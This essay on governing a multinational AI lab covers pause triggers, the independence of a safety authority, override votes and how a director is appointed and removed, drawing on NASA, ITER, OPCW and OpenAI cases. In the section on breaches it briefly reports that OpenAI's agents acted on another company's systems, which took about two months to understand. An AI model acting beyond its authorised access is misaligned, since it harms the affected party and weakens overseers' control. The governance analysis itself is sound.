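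Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could bring an expensive pause. A joint lab would have the same incentive, and harsher automatic consequences would make it more tempting to find that a model falls just short. That is an argument for triggers that start a short pause and a review.

A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. A joint lab's charter is harder to change if no member can amend it alone. Forethought's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" would at first let the United States amend it alone, so an automatic pause written into that treaty would be hardly firmer than Anthropic's policy.

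Anthropic paused later in 2026, though no rule required it. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the weights. So leaders under pressure do sometimes stop, but Anthropic chose the timing itself, and a commenter on that post asked how anyone could tell the delay from a normal gap between training runs.

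The delay may also have achieved little, because research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If the founders want a pause to slow the lab down, it has to cover research as well as the training run.

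### Compute as a trigger

Compute is the easiest condition to check. The lab can work out a run's total in advance from the number of chips and the hours it will use them, so the pause can take effect before the model exists. A compute limit also leaves less room for argument than a judgement about danger.

Forethought's draft treaty limits training outside the project to 10²⁷ operations. A member that wants permission to exceed this limit must accept checks that the model will not become able to automate much of AI research. The project can change the limit as algorithms improve.

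The compute threshold was already too high by the end of 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A member of Intelsat for AGI could therefore have trained most of them without asking for approval.

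According to IT之家, McCandlish said much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. He added that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶, which seems a fair reading. Even so, a line that catches only the one or two largest models of a year is a weak safeguard if others come close to them in ability.

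Any fixed line also loosens with time. The draft treaty to halt AI development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep catching the same ability, a line L would have to fall after t years to

L(t) = L(0) / 3ᵗ

A threshold of 10²⁷ would need to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three. Progress is also less steady than this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

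The charter could handle this by lowering the line by two thirds every year unless the council votes to keep it, so that a busy or divided council doesn't loosen the rule by doing nothing. Forethought's draft doesn't count moving the line as a major decision, so the United States could presumably raise it alone.

A lower compute threshold stops more harmless models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for American law, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would apply only to developers that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research each year. Revenue would mean little for a joint lab, so its charter could instead require tests above a low compute threshold and trigger a pause based on the results.

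The charter must also define which compute counts. Anthropic's figures include the later stages of training, according to backslashN. Nesov guesses that some Claude models continued the training of older ones or learned from a larger model. If so, counting only the last run would understate the compute used to make them. A joint lab should include the compute of every earlier model that a new one builds on in the new model's total.

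*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, regardless of the size of any one run. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. A joint lab owns or rents its chips, so it could record how they are used from the first day, and a pause could start automatically when capabilities research exceeded the limit.

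### How test scores mislead

A test of what a model can do is closer to what the members worry about, but the score can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

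Some tests also lack questions hard enough to measure the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle at least 16 hours of work, near the limit of METR's tests. A trigger set at 40 hours could not start a pause until somebody wrote longer tasks.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius. Moving from 80% to 90% on a test may reflect a small or an enormous gain in ability. Founders who set a trigger at 90% because today's best model scores 80% would not know how much more capable a model would have to become to trigger the pause.

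*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses a smoother measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each lab adopt limits based partly on loss and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

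Borderline results will be common. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved thought it probably had not.

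A trigger at exactly 2 would treat an estimate of 1.97 as safe. The charter could instead start a pause whenever 2 falls within the estimate's margin of error. If testers could measure the acceleration to within 0.2, any estimate above 1.8 would start a pause. That would produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if the pause is short.

### Breaches and missed reports

Other triggers depend on events, such as someone copying the lab's weights. A pause wouldn't recover the copied weights, but it could keep the thief from getting a better model. This trigger works only once somebody recognises the breach, and in 2026 OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had done on another company's systems. A rival government could also hack the lab to force a pause. The charter could limit the trigger to breaches that reach the weights or the training machines, and end the pause once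 the lab has fixed the security flaw.

A missed safety report is a simpler trigger because nobody has to judge anything. Suppose the lab must deliver a report every four weeks during a training run, and permission to continue lapses the day after the deadline if the report is late. A manager could file an empty report, so the charter should list the tests that each report must contain. The report's author could also stop the lab by not writing it, so a second team should have the right to file one.

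| Trigger | What starts the pause | Who can confirm it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A run reaches a set number of operations | Anyone with the chip records | Better algorithms make the line obsolete |
| Test score | A model scores above a set level | The testers | Results are often ambiguous |
| Security breach | An intruder reaches the weights | Security staff, sometimes late | A rival could cause one |
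| Missed report | The deadline passes | Anyone with a calendar | A thin report satisfies it |

### Designs that stop first and argue later

Several proposals combine an automatic start with a later political decision. One is Forethought's convention, the month of treaty talks during which the United States would pause frontier development. According to MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, the convention would start once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed a threshold defined by technical benchmarks. The threshold should come early enough that no country is far ahead of the rest, but late enough that politicians can see the danger and delegates can use AI to help them negotiate.

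Forethought itself doubts whether the enforcement and technical details would work. The month also looks short. Governments took two months to agree on the UN Charter in 1945, after the great powers had drafted much of it the year before, and Intelsat's permanent agreement took 27 months. To finish in a month, the delegates would need nearly finished texts on the first day.

The draft agreement to halt AI development sets much lower limits than Forethought does. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's figure, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. After the agreement takes effect, a technical body can change the limits, and an executive council, initially the United States and China, can overrule it. If overruling requires both governments to agree,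 the technical body's decision stands when they disagree, which favours caution.

The UN "snapback" rule, which Britain, France and Germany used in 2025 to bring back sanctions on Iran, reversed the default in a similar way. Once they had given notice, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Only four of the 15 members voted to do so, while nine voted against and two abstained. Under the usual rule, the three countries would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

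The 30 days also gave time to bargain. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they reached no deal. A joint lab would have to pause a training run before bargaining, because the run might finish within the 30 days.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but supports "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. One proposal he favours is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to develop its successors. The period would start with each such model and end automatically. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and wants a longer period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

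### Who certifies, and how the pause ends

Even an automatic pause needs someone to declare that its condition has been met. Anthropic makes that judgement about its own thresholds. On 10 November 2026 it stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Using forecasts makes sense because measured progress lags behind the research that caused it, but outsiders can't easily check them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

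A joint lab could let its testing body and one outside evaluator each certify that a trigger has been met, and either certification would start the pause. The director should not be able to block them, and both should be able to show their evidence to every member government. Anyone who disagreed could appeal, but the pause would continue during the appeal.

The charter must also define who can invoke a trigger. The United States tried to use the Iran snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members said it no longer had the right to do so, and most governments ignored the sanctions it declared. A lab's charter could avoid such a dispute by stating that a member loses this right when it gives notice to leave.

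How a pause ends depends on what triggered it. If the trigger was a security gap or a late report, the lab can fix the problem and resume work. But if testing found that a model has a dangerous capability, pausing won't remove it. Anthropic's old policy handled this by letting work continue once the required safeguards were in place. That fails when nobody knows how to build the safeguards, as with protection against the best state hackers.

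The draft agreement would keep its halt until, for example, alignment researchers had years of proven success and the world had strong controls on misuse. Its drafters leave the exact conditions open and expect that meeting them could take decades. UN sanctions on Iran also have no end date, and lifting them again would take a Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

For a lab that intends to keep working, every trigger could start the same two-week pause, after which the council's rules on extending a pause and restarting work would apply. Whenever the council let work resume after a capability trigger, it would also have to set a new threshold. Otherwise the next model would probably cross the old one too, and the lab would stop again with every release.

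## How independent should the lab's safety authority be?

Automatic triggers still depend on people to run the tests and interpret the results, and in a joint lab those people would work for the safety authority. The council or the director will sometimes dislike their findings, so the charter has to specify what the authority can do when they disagree and how to protect its experts from dismissal over their findings.

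### From advice to a final veto

| Power | What the authority can do | Who can still go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | The council or director, at once | The expert boards in "Building CERN for AI" |
| Demand answers | Require information and a written reply | The council or director, after replying | The board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants |
| Delay | Hold up a step for a fixed time | The council or director, once the time runs out | The House of Lords, which can delay most British bills for about a year |
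| Veto subject to override | Stop a step unless enough members overrule it | A large majority | The US president's veto, which two thirds of each house of Congress can override |
| Final veto | Stop a step | Nobody, until the authority agrees | The French nuclear regulator's power over ITER |

The weaker powers work best when a stronger one backs them. Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervision as their model for AI labs. A bank supervisor first asks, then warns, then orders, and banks heed the warning because they know an order can follow. The supervisor also has to be willing to give the order. The Swiss regulator FINMA raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

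For AI labs, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short, published list of actions that a supervisor may stop, such as starting a training run above a set amount of compute or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. They also want this power tested under independent observation. A joint lab's safety authority could run such a test by halting a minor training run once a year.

### What makes an authority independent

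Experts are not independent just because of their title. To judge independence, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". At NASA, a team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

The director of a joint lab should have no part in choosing or dismissing the safety authority's members. Limiting these experts to one term removes any incentive to please the council in the hope of reappointment, and the charter can allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that several companies pay into a common fund, so that no lab pays its own supervisor. In a joint lab, only the council would fund the authority, and it could cut the authority's budget after an unwelcome veto. Setting the budget as a fixed share of training spending for several years would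 make such cuts harder.

The authority also needs to run its own tests on models, including those still in training, instead of relying on engineers' summaries. Staff must be able to warn it safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sends an employee's technical disagreement to a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for an AI project, in which a stand-in argues the case so that the employee stays anonymous.

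She also wants stronger legal protection. American law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove for a model that has not yet done anything. In a joint lab with legal immunity, staff might be unable to sue over retaliation. CERN's employees take such disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and an AI lab's staff could do the same.

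The authority should write the public summary itself, because published warnings are harder to ignore. The council could remove details that would help an attacker, but not the conclusion.

### An expert board for a one-nation project

Hastings-Woodhouse's "Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project" proposes that Congress give a civilian board of experts legal power to decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of compute, and whether it may use a finished model internally for particular kinds of research. Engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. If they could not make one, the project would not proceed.

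The NRC, whose five commissioners set binding rules, is the closest model for these powers. The board that oversees the nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but need not accept. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows that board's appointment rules, which resemble the NRC's. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires members to have expertise in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

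Finding the equivalent experts in AI is harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would therefore choose members for their knowledge of those risks rather than their machine learning publications, and would look for them among government testers and independent research groups such as METR.

The board could order a halt, but it would not make strategic decisions, such as whether to negotiate with a rival afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurry, because fear of a rival can affect how much risk an expert will accept.

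She also proposes separate teams for auditing and risk monitoring. The audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether its methods worked, while the risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Neither team would manage the risks. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals, warned that mixing risk estimation with risk management distorts the estimates. It did not recommend separating the staff, however, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse favours separation with regular joint meetings. She concedes that there is no established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

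### When several states appoint the experts

A joint lab has no Senate, and the easiest replacement would be for each government to appoint one expert. But governments would probably pick people who shared their views, and might instruct them. The experts would then repeat the council's arguments in more technical terms.

The council could instead elect five experts, each by a two-thirds vote, from a list drawn up by the members' scientific academies. A limit on nationality could replace the limit on party membership. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", for example, a rule of one expert per country would still let the Five Eyes countries fill a majority of the seats, so the charter might also cap them at two seats in total.

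The authority would be slow to capture if its five members each served a single five-year term, with one seat falling vacant every year. A group of governments that won every appointment would need two to three years to fill three of the five seats. Longer terms would protect the authority better, but its experts' knowledge would become outdated.

Members can also disable a body by refusing to fill its seats. The World Trade Organization appoints the judges of its appeals body by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments from 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A joint lab's charter could keep experts in office until a successor arrives, or give a seat to the academies' first choice if the council has not filled it within 60 days.

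The host state could also exert influence less visibly, through security clearances. If experts needed an American clearance to see the models, Washington could reject a Dutch or Japanese candidate without casting a vote. The members would need a shared clearance process with a deadline and a right of appeal.

The member governments will also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question. The NRC requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. A council could set a similar limit and leave the experts to apply it. Suppose it accepted a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe over five years, and the lab took 20 risky steps a year. Each step could then carry a risk of about one in 100,000. No practical number of tests can confirm a figure that low, so the experts would still have to rely heavily on judgement.

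### Two boards under member control

"Building CERN for AI" proposes that experts advise and audit while governments decide. It suggests weighting governments' votes partly by investment and requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues think AI has become so political that a neutral-looking board would only invite hidden influence, so they want politicians on the governing board.

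The Mission Alignment board would audit strategic decisions and publish part of its findings, independently of management. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. This protects the board from a hostile council, but it can also let the board shut out people who disagree with it.

The Scaling & Deployment board would be outside the executive director's authority. It would help the lab's leaders write the safety rules, then audit how the lab applied them and share responsibility for daily compliance. This creates a conflict, because experts who helped write a rule may be slow to notice that it is failing. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate teams would avoid this.

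This board might have more power than its advisory title implies. Under the blueprint, the governments approve major scaling decisions that the board "proposed". If the governments could approve only what the board's experts had proposed, the experts could block a larger model by never proposing it. Elsewhere the blueprint describes the board's role as making recommendations, so the founders would have to choose between the two readings.

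### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the shuttle programme was responsible for both its schedule and its own exceptions to technical rules. It recommended an independent technical authority that alone could grant exceptions, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

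NASA gave the role to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. Disagreements now go up through management, to NASA's administrator if necessary, and a project manager may proceed at risk in the meantime. This arrangement is weaker than the one the investigators recommended.

Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying because more foam might come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but that does not prove Griffin was right, since risky flights usually succeed. In a joint lab, the person responsible for the schedule should not have sole power to overrule the experts, especially since few AI failures would leave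 a similar fallback.

### The French regulator and ITER

ITER's treaty requires it to follow French nuclear safety law, so its seven members cannot overrule the French regulator on safety. The regulator required ITER to get permission before starting the irreversible part of the reactor's assembly, and in January 2022 it refused permission. Some sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel did not fit together well enough to weld, and the regulator also had doubts about the radiation shielding and the load on the concrete base.

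By that November, ITER had announced that the sections needed repairs. The regulator had been right about the welds, and stopping before welding cost far less than cutting the vessel apart afterwards would have. ITER could still do reversible work. It lowered a first section into the reactor pit in May 2022 and lifted it out for repair the following year.

The regulator's five commissioners served single six-year terms. The French president chose three, and the heads of the two houses of parliament chose one each. No other ITER member had a say in these appointments, although all of them bore the cost of the delay. If a host's regulator had the same power over a joint AI lab, the host would gain another veto, which is a reason for the members to create their own authority. That authority's power has to cover every site because, while ITER could not move its reactor, an AI lab could move a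 training run to a data centre in another country.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left four months later, when the company made it an independent board committee. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit company under a non-profit foundation, subject to conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

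OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety decisions. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to have no seat on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation's other directors may sit on both boards. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, interprets the terms as letting the foundation halt a model's release.

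Formally, this amounts to a veto by people who must ignore profit, but the committee depends on tests by staff who answer to management. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A committee with its own testers would not have to worry about such a reorganisation.

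In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that the company can withhold a model, but not that the committee could resist executives who wanted to release one.

Other companies promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most policies left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. An AI company that builds models for a joint lab under contract would probably bring such a policy, and the members should not accept it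 in place of their own safety authority.

### Should the veto be final?

The best argument for giving the safety authority a final veto is that a council is most likely to override its experts when it most needs them. If a rival is about to release a stronger model, every member feels the same pressure, so a high voting threshold may not help. The authority would also face less lobbying, because governments would gain little by persuading each other to override it.

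However, a final veto would let perhaps three unelected experts stop a project that nine governments had paid for, and voters could not reverse their decision. Courts and nuclear regulators have similar power, but they apply laws and engineering standards that others wrote. AI has few such standards, so the experts would impose their own view of acceptable risk. Governments that could not overrule the authority would also have more reason to fill it with allies or leave it short of members, as happened to the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

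Each argument seems right for a different kind of decision. A final veto suits narrow questions with a clear standard, such as whether the lab has finished the tests its own rules require. When the experts judge that a model is too dangerous, the council should be able to overrule them, but not easily.

### A veto with a high override vote

A suspensive veto blocks a step until enough members vote to override it. If approving a step already takes seven of nine votes, overriding the experts' veto must take more than seven. Otherwise, the members who approved the step could immediately cancel the veto.

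In the earlier pause example, each of the nine members votes to stop 10% of safe steps and 70% of dangerous ones, so each would vote to override 90% of mistaken vetoes and 30% of correct ones.

| Votes needed to override | Mistaken vetoes overridden | Correct vetoes overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 7 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 77% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 39% | 0.002% |

Requiring eight of the council's nine votes to override a veto looks like a sensible compromise. The council would correct about three quarters of the authority's mistakes, and any two members could uphold a veto. Requiring all nine votes would let a single government uphold a veto for its own reasons, such as protecting a domestic company.

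These figures assume that members judge independently. If all nine followed one shared report half the time, about 15% of correct vetoes would be overridden even under the eight-vote rule, and requiring all nine votes would barely help. The charter could reduce this risk by forbidding an override vote for two weeks after a veto, while at least two governments run their own tests. Members who vote to override should also give written reasons, which the authority would publish beside its own.

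A vote to overrule the experts has to count members rather than money. If only the founders in "Intelsat for AGI" voted, the United States would have more than three quarters of the votes by equity and could overrule the experts almost alone. If each member had one vote, it would need seven others to agree. The United States would probably resist this, but it could still stop a step. It would lose only the power to go ahead when the experts and at least two allies objected.

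A simple majority could override the safety authority's veto of steps that the lab can undo, such as giving a model access to one more internal database. After an override, the authority should keep its access to the model and be able to veto again, but only on new evidence.

### A possible outside check

The members choose the safety authority, fund it and can overrule it, so countries outside the lab may reasonably doubt its independence. In September 2026, a group of leaders called for an international institution that could partly address this doubt. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders also asked companies for mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.

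By 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The first published list included only four of MacAskill's nine founders: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. At the United Nations that week, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026).

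A second declaration in November, the Paris Call, cited the first. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked a way to enforce its commitments.

The September call asks states only to "explore" an institution and mentions no power to stop anyone. Such an institution would be most useful to a joint lab if it inspected the lab's safety authority, checking whether the authority's experts had seen the models they cleared, whether its budget had shrunk after a veto, and how often the council had overruled it. Even before the institution exists, founders could use the charter to require the authority to notify outside states in good standing of every override before the vetoed step goes ahead.

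## How would the lab's director be chosen, supervised and removed?

The council chooses the director, though the safety authority can stop the director from taking a particular step. MacAskill's main proposal has no rule for choosing the director, and Forethought's draft treaty does not list the choice among the major decisions. In "Intelsat for AGI", the United States could therefore presumably hire and dismiss the director alone.

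Older organisations give more members a say. The table compares the founding texts of CERN, ITER and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). ITER's rules come from the agreement accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

| | CERN | ITER | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Two thirds of all member states | All seven members together | The conference of member states, on its executive council's recommendation |
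| Term | Set by the council, usually five years | Five years, with one extension of up to five | Four years, renewable once |
| Who can dismiss | Two thirds of all member states | All seven members together | No rule in the treaty |
| Grounds for dismissal | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Acting head | The council names one once the job is vacant | No rule in the agreement | No rule in the treaty |

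If each of nine members had a one-in-ten chance of objecting to any candidate, a council that needed unanimity would reject about six candidates in ten, while one that needed seven votes would reject about one in twenty. Unanimity also makes dismissal very difficult, because one loyal government can keep a director in office until the end of the term.

At CERN, a search committee proposes candidates for director, and it shortlisted three for the latest appointment, according to Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss*. The council's rules have members vote by secret ballot, so a small state can oppose a large funder's favourite without annoying it. The council chose Mark Thomson in November 2024 for a term starting in January 2026, CERN announced. An AI lab could not plan so far ahead, because its new director would inherit models that nobody had designed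 at the time of the vote.

### Nationality and deputies

Founders can bargain over the director's job. After Japan lost to the EU in the competition to host ITER, Euratom promised in return to support a Japanese nominee as director-general, let Japanese suppliers make some of Euratom's share of the parts, and accept extra Japanese staff, according to the European Commission. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that the partners later extended this privilege to a second Japanese director, Osamu Motojima. The deal helped settle where to build the reactor, but it left the other members with little choice of director for ten years.

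The country hosting a joint AI lab already has power over the buildings and perhaps over exports, so the other members might reasonably bar its nationals from the director's job for the first term.

ITER's members also divided the deputies' posts among themselves. By November 2013 ITER had filled all of them except India's, according to ITER Organization's *Council takes important technical and managerial decisions*. Motojima called the deputies an essential link to the domestic agencies, through which each member supplies its parts of the reactor. National deputies may help governments trust a lab, but in an AI lab they would also have daily access to unreleased models while owing their jobs to a government.

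CERN gives the director more control: the director-general proposes the other directors, and the council appoints them. An AI lab could do the same and limit each country to one or two senior posts. The deputies' contracts should also end soon after a new director arrives. At the World Trade Organization, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala ended two deputies' contracts shortly after becoming director-general in 2021, and an international tribunal has since ordered the organisation to compensate them (Kanth, 2026, *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*).

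### ITER's 2013 assessment

Every two years, ITER's council must appoint an independent assessor to examine how well the project is managed. The assessor has access to all staff, books and records, and reports only to the council. In 2013 the council appointed a firm led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories. By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to Science (2014).

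Madia's team called ITER's leadership weak and found too many layers of senior managers. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, those managers had insisted on keeping the official schedule after staff drew up more realistic ones, and had not let staff challenge it openly.

Madia's team also criticized the council, which had ignored many recommendations from a 2009 assessment. The team blamed this on the council's reliance on consensus. It also found that politics often swayed members' votes, and that acting only by unanimity had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. It urged the council to act like a company's board of directors and make difficult decisions even without consensus.

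The council restricted the report to a small group of senior managers and council members, but the New Yorker published the summary. In February 2014 the council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). Madia's team had wanted a quicker change of director. The council chose Bernard Bigot, head of France's atomic energy commission, in November 2014 and appointed him in March 2015, according to ITER Organization's *Extraordinary ITER Council appoints new Director-General* (2015). His appointment came about 17 months after the assessment and only about three months before Motojima's term was due to end.

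Bigot writes in *Pull together for fusion* that he took the job on condition that he had full authority over the whole ITER project. He set up a board that brought his managers and the domestic agencies together at least once a month. These changes did not solve ITER's problems. His successor, Pietro Barabaschi, has since reorganised the project again and adopted a new schedule (Barabaschi, 2025).

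ITER had an independent assessor with full access, so it had enough warning. A joint lab's council should have to vote on each recommendation from its assessor by a fixed date, under a rule that does not require unanimity. Two years between assessments would also be too long for an AI lab, which could release dozens of models in that time.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, for a second term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor, asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, acting secretively and damaging staff morale. Bustani has said that Washington really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have exposed the country to OPCW inspections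 a year before the American invasion.

The United States first proposed a motion of no confidence in the executive council. It won 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two thirds of the council's 41 members. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, which dismissed Bustani with immediate effect on 22 April, by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions had helped him in the council because the majority was a share of all members, but they did not count in the special session, so the votes of slightly under half the states present were enough to remove him.

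Bustani complained to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its director-general was not an ordinary staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*. It held that Bustani was an international civil servant, and that ending such an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political.

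The judges found the stated reason for Bustani's dismissal, a "lack of confidence" in him, extremely vague. They reasoned that a fixed term could not protect the head of an international organisation from pressure if the states that made the appointment could end it whenever they liked. They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the person had defended themselves before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had been able to answer the accusations, but no such body had heard his case.

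The tribunal set the dismissal aside in July 2003, 15 months after the vote. By then the OPCW had a new director-general, and Bustani was not asking for his job back. He received his pay up to May 2005, less what he was paid on leaving, plus €50,000 for the harm to him and €5,000 in costs.

A government that wants a director gone can easily afford a few years' salary in compensation. Such a payment protects the director's income but not the organisation's independence, so an independent hearing has to come before the dismissal. The ruling could also affect CERN, whose staff use the same tribunal. CERN's convention lists no grounds for dismissal, but a director-general whom the members dismissed without a hearing would have a good chance of winning damages.

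### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

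The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, but replaced her within three days with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of the employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Murati signed the letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. By the following Wednesday Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

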